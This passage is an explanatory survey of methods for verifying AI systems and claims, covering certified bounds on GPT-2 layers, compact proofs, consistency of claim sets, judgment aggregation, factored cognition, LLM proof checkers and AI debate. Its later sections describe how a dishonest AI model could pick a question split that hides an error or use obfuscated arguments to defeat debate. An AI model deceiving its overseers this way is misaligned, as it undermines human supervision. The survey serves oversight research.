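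To certify the whole model, the input sets would also have to be larger. Ladner and Althoff estimate that the sets for GPT-2's layer 6 are about five times too small. In the table, increasing the allowed change fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplied the retrained autoencoder's certified error by about 190, which suggests that enlarging the sets would greatly increase the certified error. Larger sets alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, and the model or its stand-ins will probably have to become more robust as well.

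### Why chained bounds become too loose

If a set contains everything one layer can output, and the verifier calculates everything the next layer could output from that set, the result is still valid. But the set also contains values the first layer can never produce, which the verifier has to treat as possible, and the next layer adds more of these impossible values.

Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, and both numbers start between −1 and 1. The possible pairs form a square, and after one rotation its corners reach 1.41 along each axis, so an upright box around it must extend that far too. If the verifier keeps only this box and repeats the process, the box reaches 2 after two layers and 64 after twelve, the number of blocks in GPT-2. The actual numbers never exceed 1.41, because rotations don't stretch anything. Ladner and Althoff require upright boxes between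 blocks because containment is then easy to check, so their plan must account for this kind of growth.

A verifier that combined the twelve rotations before drawing a box would avoid the growth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for claims about attention, such as which token a head attends to most. They try to prove that a claim holds for every small change to the model's input. When they calculated a new set after each layer, they could certify nothing in GPT-2's second layer. When they instead approximated all the preceding computation by one linear function, they certified 47.9% of cases. A search for counterexamples found none in 78.1% of cases, so no sound method could have certified more than that. For these deeper layers, they estimate the linear approximation's error from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety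 factor, so the result is strong evidence but not a complete proof.

Multiplying limits on how much each layer stretches differences can give an even looser bound. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the layer-error bound and applies the bound to TinyLlama, a language model with 22 blocks. Andric calculated stretching limits between about 160,000 and 600,000 for five of the blocks. The limits for blocks 5, 10, 15 and 20 alone multiply to about 3 × 10²¹, which would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to about 6 × 10¹⁸. The largest error observed on ten test prompts was about 2.

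Actual stretching was far smaller in one experiment. When Andric weakened the MLP in block 15, that block's output changed by up to 4.3 and the model's final activations by up to 42, about a tenfold increase over six blocks. The experiments test how local errors combine more than they test interpretation, because Andric's stand-ins copy the original weights and are no easier to understand. Andric also measured the local errors on test prompts, so even the enormous bound is not guaranteed to hold for new inputs.

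### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had already met the problem of accumulating errors in much smaller models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to.

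The aim was to use this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy without running a model on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case for accuracy. A good explanation leaves out little that matters, so it should give a short proof of a high minimum accuracy. The table shows averages over the 151 models for three of the 102 proof strategies.

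| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs are equally valid but guarantee less. Among proofs of similar length that relied on a simplified account of attention, the guarantees were higher for models that the account fitted better. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the guarantee to measure how faithful an explanation is. Unlike a test on examples, a proof has to allow for everything the explanation omits.

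What limited the shortest proofs was noise, meaning small parts of the model in which the researchers found no structure. A product of four matrices determines how much attention the model pays to each number. After they removed the parts they understood, the remaining noise could change the difference between two attention scores by about 2 at most. Multiplying out the matrices and bounding the result gave a limit of about 12. Bounding each matrix separately gave

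3.79 × 1.53 × 1.51 × 3.78 × √2 ≈ 47

where √2 converts the product into a limit on the difference between two scores. Each separate bound is correct, but together they allow for the possibility that every matrix amplifies the noise in the same direction. Ruling that out required multiplying the matrices, which is the work the short proof was meant to avoid.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such noise stays small. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates would be more useful, but a conclusion based on them could be false even if every calculation was correct.

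Later researchers extended the method to more complicated tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) includes a formal proof about the MLP in a model that does clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 can equal 2. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), compact proofs have also given meaningful guarantees for models trained on other group operations (a broader class of such arithmetic), and more detailed explanations gave better bounds. That paper builds proofs from crosscoders, which are sparse networks that can find features shared by several layers. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder, so researchers wouldn't have to design each proof by hand.

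### Circuits with proved guarantees

For small enough networks, a verifier can check the whole network at once instead of combining checks of its parts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this approach to find circuits in image-recognition networks. They give the verifier the full network and a copy in which everything outside the circuit is held at fixed values. Both receive the same image, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other for every image in a set. The search starts with the full network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

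By design, every circuit they found this way met the guarantee. When they tested each removal only on sample images, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits met it, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components on the CIFAR-10 images compared with 16 for the others. However, finding one took about 50 minutes on average instead of a fraction of a second, even though these networks are tiny compared with language models.

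A second guarantee concerns the values of components outside the circuit. Researchers often set these to zero or to their averages, and the circuit might work only with those values. Hadad and colleagues let these components take any values that some image in the set would produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits chosen with zeros or averages passed this stricter test.

Their work also shows when removing components one at a time is enough to establish that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose a circuit combines x₂ and two copies of x₁ with XOR. The copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component changes the output, so all three look necessary. But removing both copies of x₁ doesn't change the output.

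This cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose a group of components could be removed without making the circuit unfaithful. Putting back all but one of them would keep it faithful, so that one could have been removed alone. Therefore, if removing each component on its own makes the circuit unfaithful, removing any group does too.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds if a circuit must meet both guarantees and the components outside it may take any mixture of values from different images. This condition is demanding in real networks, because components that respond to the same part of an image usually vary together.

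In language models, certified circuits are still much more limited. Zhang and colleagues examined two GPT-2 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated words. One head attended mainly to the earlier copy of a repeated name on all 60 prompts, and the other did so on 36. The verifier certified that very small changes to the input would not change the first head's main target on any of the 60 prompts, but it could certify this for the second head on only one. A claim that requires both heads to be stable therefore had a proof for only one prompt.

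*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing or modifying models so that specific claims about their circuits are easier to check. A solver can then prove that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program for every input in a stated range, or return an input on which the two differ. When a circuit is too hard to encode directly, the solver checks a simpler stand-in for it. The paper does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

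## Pieces that agree in pairs but cannot all be true

Any two of the claims x = y, y = z and x ≠ z can be true together, but all three cannot. Someone who compares them two at a time will find no conflict, just as the agents who converted the length of a beam between three units found no error until they went around the whole loop.

Checking larger groups does not solve the problem. Suppose the first 99 claims are z₁ = z₂, z₂ = z₃ and so on up to z₉₉ = z₁₀₀, and the 100th is z₁₀₀ ≠ z₁. Any 99 of the claims can be true together, so someone who checked every group of 99 would still miss the contradiction. A reader who followed the whole loop would know that at least one claim was false, whereas the author in the preface paradox only has good reason to expect a mistake.

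*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a similar chain to show why splitting a set of claims in half and checking each half is not enough. The paper also tests a search method for finding such conflicts. A language model first judges whether the whole set is consistent. If it is not, the search tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves pass, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the search holds one half fixed while it narrows down the other, and then does the reverse. It ends with a group of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

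Claude Sonnet 4.5 received sets of 24 to 32 factual claims with a few planted contradictions. It kept 62% of the valid claims when it had to pick out the largest consistent subset in one step, and 96% with the search. On a second collection, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98% without the search and 96% with it. The contradictions in the first collection were all between pairs of claims, so the result does not measure how often models miss a conflict among three or more.

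### Distributions that fit together but have no whole

The same thing can happen with probabilities, even when no combination of values is impossible. Suppose three surveys of one population ask about the yes-or-no traits A, B and C. One survey covers A and B, another B and C, and the last A and C. Each survey finds the same pattern:

| | Second trait: yes | Second trait: no |
|---|---|---|
| First trait: yes | 10% | 40% |
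| First trait: no | 40% | 10% |

Each table is a possible distribution, and the surveys agree where they overlap, since each trait has a frequency of 50% in both surveys that cover it. But no population could produce all three tables, so at least one survey must be wrong. Each question has only two possible answers, so at least two of a person's three answers must match, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. In each survey, 80% of people give different answers to the two questions, which implies an average of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 differing pairs per person, above the maximum of 2.

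Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011) treat the problem in general in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*. If each piece assigns definite values, such as A = 1 and B = 0, and the pieces agree on their overlaps, merging them always produces a consistent whole. If each piece is instead a probability distribution, the pieces may agree on their overlaps and still have no joint distribution that fits them all. Finding a joint distribution requires solving linear equations for the probability of each complete assignment of values, with no probability allowed to be negative. There are 8 unknowns for three yes-or-no quantities and more than a billion for thirty.

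Their main interest is quantum physics. In one example, Alice can make measurement a or a′ and Bob can make b or b′. The results of a and b always agree, those of a′ and b agree 75% of the time, those of a and b′ also agree 75% of the time, and those of a′ and b′ agree only 25% of the time. If all four results existed at once, a′ and b′ could differ only when at least one of the other three pairs differed. By the union bound, they would differ at most 50% of the time, but in the example they differ 75% of the time. This contradiction is a form of Bell's theorem. All four distributions are correct, but Alice cannot make both of her measurements together, so the four results need not have a joint distribution. When pieces fail to fit together, one of them may contain an error, or the assumed whole may not exist.

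### When agreement in pairs is enough

Whether agreement in pairs guarantees a consistent whole depends on which variables the pieces share. A collection of pieces is acyclic if they can be arranged in a tree so that, for every variable, the pieces containing it form a connected part of the tree. The pieces AB, BC and CD are acyclic because placing them in a line in that order meets this condition. The pieces AB, BC and AC are not acyclic, because whichever piece goes in the middle, the other two share a variable that it lacks.

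An algorithm by Graham tests whether a collection of pieces is acyclic. It repeatedly deletes any variable that appears in only one piece and any piece that lies inside another, until neither step applies. The collection is acyclic exactly when nothing remains. Neither step applies to AB, BC and AC, so that collection is cyclic. Adding a piece ABC, which checks all three variables together, makes it acyclic because the other three pieces then lie inside ABC.

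In *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions* (1962), Vorob'ev found the exact condition under which probability distributions that agree in pairs always have a joint distribution. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved a matching theorem for database tables in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983), apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's work. In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020), Atserias and Kolaitis show that both conditions amount to acyclicity and prove one theorem that covers both cases. Agreement in pairs guarantees a consistent whole if the pieces are acyclic, but otherwise some family of pieces over the same variables agrees in pairs and has no consistent whole.

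The proof of the positive half builds the whole one piece at a time. For the chain AB, BC, CD, one draws a and b from the first distribution, then c from the second given b, and then d from the third given c:

P(a, b, c, d) = P(a, b) × P(b, c)/P(b) × P(c, d)/P(c)

The result clearly matches the first piece. It matches the second because the first two pieces give b the same distribution, so drawing b from the first and c from the second reproduces P(b, c). It matches the third for the same reason.

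Suppose each piece in this chain follows the survey table, so neighbours agree 20% of the time. The construction then makes A and D agree 39.2% of the time. Other joint distributions also fit the three pieces, but A and D cannot agree more than 60% of the time in any of them. This is because at least one neighbouring pair must agree whenever A and D agree, and the three pairs' chances of agreeing add up to 60%.

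Now add a fourth piece, DA, in which both variables are still "yes" half the time but agree 90% of the time. It matches AB on A and CD on D, yet no whole fits all four pieces. The construction fails at this step because DA shares both A and D with the earlier pieces, but no single earlier piece contains both. Checking that the pieces agree in pairs therefore never tests how A and D are related. In an acyclic collection, one can always add the pieces in an order where everything a new piece shares with the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier piece.

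Even without a cycle, the pieces may not determine the whole. Vorob'ev (1963), in *Markov Measures and Markov Extensions*, proved that exactly one whole that fits the pieces has the Markov property. In the chain, this property means, for instance, that once B is known, A gives no further information about C. The construction produces this whole, but the real system may be a different one. The three pieces are therefore consistent with 39.2% for A and D but don't establish it.

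The theorem also requires each piece to list everything it allows, and any two pieces to allow exactly the same values, or give the same probabilities, for whatever they share. This is stricter than requiring that any two claims can both be true. For example, the claims "p", "if p then q" and "not q" form no cycle, and any two can be true together, but all three cannot. The theorem does not apply to them because the second claim allows p to be false and the first does not. A checker can fix this by removing from each list whatever a neighbouring piece rules out. Once p must be true, the second claim allows only the case where p and q are both true, which directly contradicts "not q".

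Cycles also make checking harder. For tables that record how often each combination occurs, *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) proves that testing whether a whole exists takes polynomial time when the pieces are acyclic and is NP-complete when they are cyclic, so probably no fast method works in every cyclic case. Pieces that form a cycle may still fit together, but agreement in pairs does not guarantee it.

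### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Groups can also reach inconsistent conclusions even when every member is consistent. In a case from the legal literature, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
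| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". As with x, y and z, any two of the court's conclusions can be true together. Any two majorities share at least one judge, and that judge consistently accepts both conclusions. All three conclusions can still conflict because three majorities may have no judge in common.

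List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least p, q, "p and q" and the negations of these. It concerns rules that turn the members' judgments into a group judgment and meet these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
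- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No such rule always produces group judgments that are complete (the group accepts each statement or its negation), consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

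The table almost proves the theorem for three judges. By anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many judges support it. The statements p, q and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all of them or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a statement it has not accepted. The argument extends to larger odd groups by adding pairs of judges with opposite views to the three. In an even group, half the members can accept "p and q" while the other half reject it, so the group must accept both the statement and its negation or neither.

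### Ways out of the dilemma

One solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the rest, in which case the court finds the defendant liable. This gives up systematicity, and it works as long as the premises are logically independent. It can also overrule everybody, as in an example from List and Pettit where three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each employee rejects a different one of three necessary conditions and accepts the other two, so every condition has majority support and the group accepts a sacrifice that all three reject. People may also disagree about which statements are the premises.

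If the judges instead vote only on the conclusion, they find the defendant not liable. The court avoids contradicting itself because it answers only one question, but it cannot give a shared reason for the verdict, since each requirement for liability was met according to a majority of the judges.

The two procedures also make different errors. Suppose each of three judges has an 80% chance of being right about each premise, independently of everything else. The table shows how often the court finds the defendant liable.

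| What is true | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one premise | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither premise | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the premises accepts more true claims of liability than voting on the conclusion, but also more false ones. The better method depends on whether rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one does more harm.

A group can also restrict the agenda, the set of statements it votes on. If every inconsistent set of statements on the agenda includes two that contradict each other, majority voting by an odd number of consistent judges gives consistent verdicts, because any two majorities share a judge, who would have to accept both statements. A court could vote on p and q and leave "p and q" off the agenda, but if it later needs a verdict on liability, it has to derive one from those votes, which is the same as voting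 on the premises.

Other solutions restrict the judges' views or the voting threshold. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma disappears if the judges can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle. The three judges in the example cannot be lined up this way. Judge 3 would have to be at one end, because the other two reject liability, but then the supporters of either p or q would be at opposite ends.

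Alternatively, a group that votes on k statements can require support from more than (k − 1)/k of its members. Fewer than 1/k then oppose each accepted statement, so at least one person accepts all of them, and they must be consistent. For the court's three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree, and the court would decide nothing. With ten questions, each answer would need more than 90% support. Even an ordinary majority can be demanding. When panels of language models in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) flagged a reasoning step only if most members had independently cited it, their recall was just 38–63%.

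### Different checkers for different subclaims

When each subclaim has only one checker, whether a person or a model, there is no vote, so List and Pettit's theorem does not apply directly. Deriving the main answer from the separate verdicts is like voting on the premises with one voter per premise. If the composition rule is valid, the answer follows from the accepted subclaims, but perhaps none of the checkers would accept that answer.

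If the subclaims are logically independent, the checkers' verdicts on them cannot contradict each other. Otherwise, one checker may accept x = y, another y = z and a third x ≠ z, and someone has to examine all three together to find the contradiction. The acyclicity theorem shows when it is enough to compare neighbouring pieces, but it applies only if each checker reports everything their piece allows, rather than a simple "yes" to each subclaim.

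If several models judge every subclaim and the main claim, and the majority decides each one, the discursive dilemma can occur even when every model is consistent. The theorem does not show how often this happens, and models that mostly agree will rarely produce it. The theorem also does not show that splitting up a question makes the answer less accurate.

A contradiction among the accepted claims proves that at least one of them is false. Consistent claims can still be false, because checkers who share a mistaken belief can agree with each other. He and colleagues also warn that deleting claims until the rest are consistent can remove a minority view that was right.

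## Splitting a question into parts that are judged separately

Some researchers hope to supervise AI systems by giving different parts of a question to different judges. A city choosing between two designs for a transit system might not have anyone who can assess a whole design. But one person could estimate the building costs, another could compare waiting times, and a third could combine their answers. *Factored Cognition*, a guide from the non-profit research group Ought, describes this approach as breaking complicated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. If the approach succeeds, people could together judge work too large or difficult for any one of them.

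### Training a model on a team's answers

The transit example comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a training method called iterated amplification. A person receives a question and asks a copy of the model a subquestion. After seeing the answer, the person can ask more subquestions, each to a separate copy, before answering the original question. The model learns to give that final answer by itself.

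At first the model's answers are random, so it learns only what a person can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those. After many rounds, its answers should resemble those of an enormous team. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person only has to demonstrate this some of the time.

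Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, each of 64 items has an arrow pointing to one of the items, and the question is where you end up after following a given number of arrows. For 32 arrows, the method splits this into two questions, first where 16 arrows lead and then where another 16 lead from there. Because the model learns from answers built on its own earlier ones, errors could build up as they do in a long argument.

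The method learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program written for each puzzle did the splitting, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split real-world questions.

The trained model also doesn't have to follow the team's reasoning steps. It learns only the answers and may find a way to treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. But someone who approved every step of the team's reasoning has not checked the model's reasoning, which may be different, just as a transcoder's mechanism may differ from an MLP's.

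### What the argument assumes

The argument that a team can judge a question its members cannot judge alone has four premises: a good way to split the question exists, someone can find it, helpers can judge the parts without seeing the whole, and combining their answers is reliable.

Christiano and colleagues support the first by pointing out that human organisations often outperform individuals. A team of model copies should be easier to run, since the copies have no competing interests and only need to do slightly better together than one copy alone. But people in successful organisations usually share a lot of background knowledge, and some judgments depend on a pattern across the whole. For example, a doctor may recognise a rare illness from five symptoms, each of which would seem harmless to a specialist who saw only that one.

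Even if a good split exists, finding it may require the understanding that the team lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an advanced model could propose the subquestions. The person would then have to judge whether the list leaves anything out. A dishonest model could also choose a split that hides an error, a problem the next section discusses.

Helpers who see only one part can misjudge it if its meaning depends on the rest. For example, they may take a sarcastic sentence literally. Showing them more of the text reduces this problem, but it also gives each helper more to read, which takes away some of the benefit of splitting the question.

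The person who combines the answers may not notice that one is wrong or that an important consideration is missing. Persuasive mistakes are especially dangerous in a large team, because people at each level choose which answers to pass on. As the three-judge court showed, sound reasoning from separately judged premises can also lead to a conclusion that most of the judges reject.

### Judges who saw one step of an argument

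Ought (2020) tested factored cognition with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Evans, one of the researchers, said the goal was to learn whether approaches such as amplification and debate could work.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step, and judged either a subclaim from the quotes or the main claim assuming the subclaims were true. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely enough.

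| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the arguments helped somewhat. Adding subclaims raised accuracy by only four percentage points over a single step with quotes, which is too little to show that splitting the argument helped. The researchers also chose the thresholds for accepting a step after seeing the data. When they tried three other settings on the arguments with subclaims, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, which is partly why accuracy depended so much on the threshold.

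The researchers examined the nine false claims accepted under one setting. In eight cases, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert could answer only with quotes from the review, and no quote could show that evidence was missing. Checking the subclaims more carefully would not have helped, because the gap was between them and the main claim.

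Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which a judge could reasonably take literally. Other parts of the review suggested they were older, and one was a college graduate, but this evidence was hard to fit into a short quote.

In the same setting, judges rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one review made a film sound good through a long description of its heroine's misfortunes, but no single sentence said much about the film's quality. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. Ought suggested using larger arguments with simpler steps and allowing rebuttals to include explanations, but had not yet tested these changes.

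### True statements in a misleading order

Language models now do much of this judging, including in fact-checking. FActScore, a 2023 method, uses a language model to break a text into atomic facts, short statements that it can check one at a time against a source. The score is the share of statements the source supports. This is more forgiving than Ought's rule, since a text with 49 true statements and one false one scores 98%, even if the false one is the main point.

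A text can also score 100% and still be misleading. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a writer mentions the outing first, the same events suggest that it provoked the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 long texts, either television transcripts or literary works, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini divided each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. The share of event pairs in the wrong order ranges from 80–90% in the easiest version to 5–15% in the hardest, which is three to six of the 45 pairs in a summary with ten events. Human annotators checked 200 of the altered summaries and found that nearly all kept the original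 events but changed the overall meaning.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how well several methods separated accurate summaries from altered ones. Each score below is roughly the percent chance that a method rates a random accurate summary above a random altered one, so guessing would score 50.

| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
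| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, while the same model, GPT-4o mini, did noticeably better when it read the whole summary. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do much better on the whole text. A stronger model would help FActScore less, because even perfect checks of the separate facts would not reveal the order.

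The altered summaries do contain false claims, namely that one event happened after another. FActScore loses these claims when it splits the text, so it never checks them. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed, restores them. It separates events from descriptions, checks each statement, and then compares the order of the events in the summary and the source. If S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, S_O is the share of event pairs in the right order, and α is the proportion of statements that describe events, the score is

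α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but half the pairs of events are in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 1, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. DoveScore was only about one point better on average than the same model given the whole text, and the only relation it checks between events is their order. It would not detect that a summary had left out an event that changes the meaning of the others.

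### Checking a proof step by step or as a whole

Mathematical proofs seem better suited to separate checks, because a good proof states what each step depends on. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives the usual composition rule as a product:

correctness = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

Each V is 1 if that step is correct given the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. With imperfect checkers, this rule tends to reject good proofs. If a checker rejects each correct step with an independent 2% probability, a correct proof with 50 steps has a 36% chance of passing.

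Checkers can also be too lenient. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to competition problems, describes a model that, like Ought's judges, failed to notice something missing. It accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input, and an argument that covered odd values of a certain number but not even ones.

Sun (2026) directly compares the two approaches in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. The test uses 21 AI-written proofs of research-level results, 11 valid and 10 flawed. Sun's method is an agent that must write out each step in more detail and list what the step uses from the rest of the proof and from outside it. The agent must prove or find a source for every outside result and confirm that the result applies. It accepts a proof only if it can verify every step, and it rechecks a step before rejecting it as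 wrong. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 3.67 | 2 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Well-organised arguments that misused unfamiliar mathematics were the most likely to fool the methods that judged the whole proof. The agent exposed these arguments by demanding sources. Its own mistakes came from conventions that experts leave unstated. In one case, it refused to assume that a group was linear (representable by matrices), although specialists in that area take this for granted.

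The agent was no more accurate overall than the simpler method of checking one sentence at a time, and with so few proofs, the differences could easily be due to chance. The wording of the question may matter as much as splitting it. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or serious gaps, instead of asking whether the proof was correct, it judged all 21 proofs correctly without a step-by-step procedure. Sun suspects that the model's training included online discussions of these problems, which would make the result uninformative.

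In the larger study, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* by Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), a language model rewrites a proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block, assuming that any earlier results the block uses are true, and checks that the block meets the conditions for using them. This is assume-guarantee reasoning in ordinary language. The blocks cannot depend on each other in a circle, so no claim can support itself.

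One competition solution proved that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as proof that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The error was easier to see once the block listed exactly what the earlier result had established.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model that read the whole original proof. On 200 competition solutions from *Hard2Verify*, both found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, the block method found more of the errors, although both missed roughly 40% after eight runs. The best labels come from mathematicians who refereed 16 AI-written research proofs and found 24 errors. In a single run,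 the block method found 66% of these and the whole-proof method 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's objections were correct.

Separate checking explains only part of this advantage. On the competition solutions, a model that read the whole rewritten proof also did better than one that read the original, so making the premises explicit helped by itself. Judging each original step separately did worse than the full method, whether or not the checker could see the whole solution. This suggests that the results also depend on where the proof is divided and what each checker sees.

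Rewriting a proof can introduce new errors. If the model corrects a mistake while rewriting, the later checks may pass even though the original proof is wrong. Barkallah and colleagues therefore sometimes had the model compare the rewrite with the original and repair any differences. Translating steps into a formal language would let a program check them, but *StepProof* (2025) found that some informal steps could not be turned into provable formal statements on their own.

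The block method already includes some checks of the whole. After the blocks are checked, a model reads all the objections together and decides which ones matter. The method performed worse without this stage. For the refereed proofs, both methods also had a separate check that the proof addressed the assigned problem.

Rejecting a proof whenever either kind of checker rejects it would catch more errors, but it would also reject more valid proofs. In Sun's experiment, the agent rejected the valid proofs 7B, 10A and 10B, while the other methods often rejected 7B, 8B and 9A. A rule that rejected a proof whenever any method did could therefore reject five of the 11 valid proofs. It would be more practical to send a proof to a mathematician when the two checkers disagree. In this small test, the mathematician would then have had a chance to accept most of the valid proofs that the agent rejected.

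## Debate and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When people split a question among many judges, somebody has to judge every part. In a debate, two AI systems argue about which part is weakest, and a human judge looks only at that part. In the basic form, recursive debate, one system (Alice) defends an answer and the other (Bob) attacks it. Alice splits the answer into subclaims that together imply it. Bob picks one to contest, Alice splits that one further, and they continue until they reach a statement small enough for the judge to decide. Bob wins if that statement is false. In the earlier example with ten subclaims at each of six levels, the judge reads one of the million statements at the bottom.

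Recursive debate is sound if every split is valid and Bob can find a false subclaim whenever there is one. Suppose Alice's answer is false. If all the subclaims were true, the answer would be true, so at least one subclaim must be false, and Bob picks it. The same reasoning applies at each later split, so after six choices the judge sees a false statement. If the answer is true and Alice knows a good argument for it, every statement is true and Bob loses whichever branch the debate follows.

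Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, met the second condition by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge with modest computing power can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which analyzes how little a judge needs to read, still assumes "all-powerful" debaters. Real AI systems have limits. If one subclaim in ten is false at each level and Bob can only guess which, he leads the judge to a false statement in one debate out of a million.

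### A flaw that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and a fast test proves this without revealing the factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

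A dishonest debater who answers "no" can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

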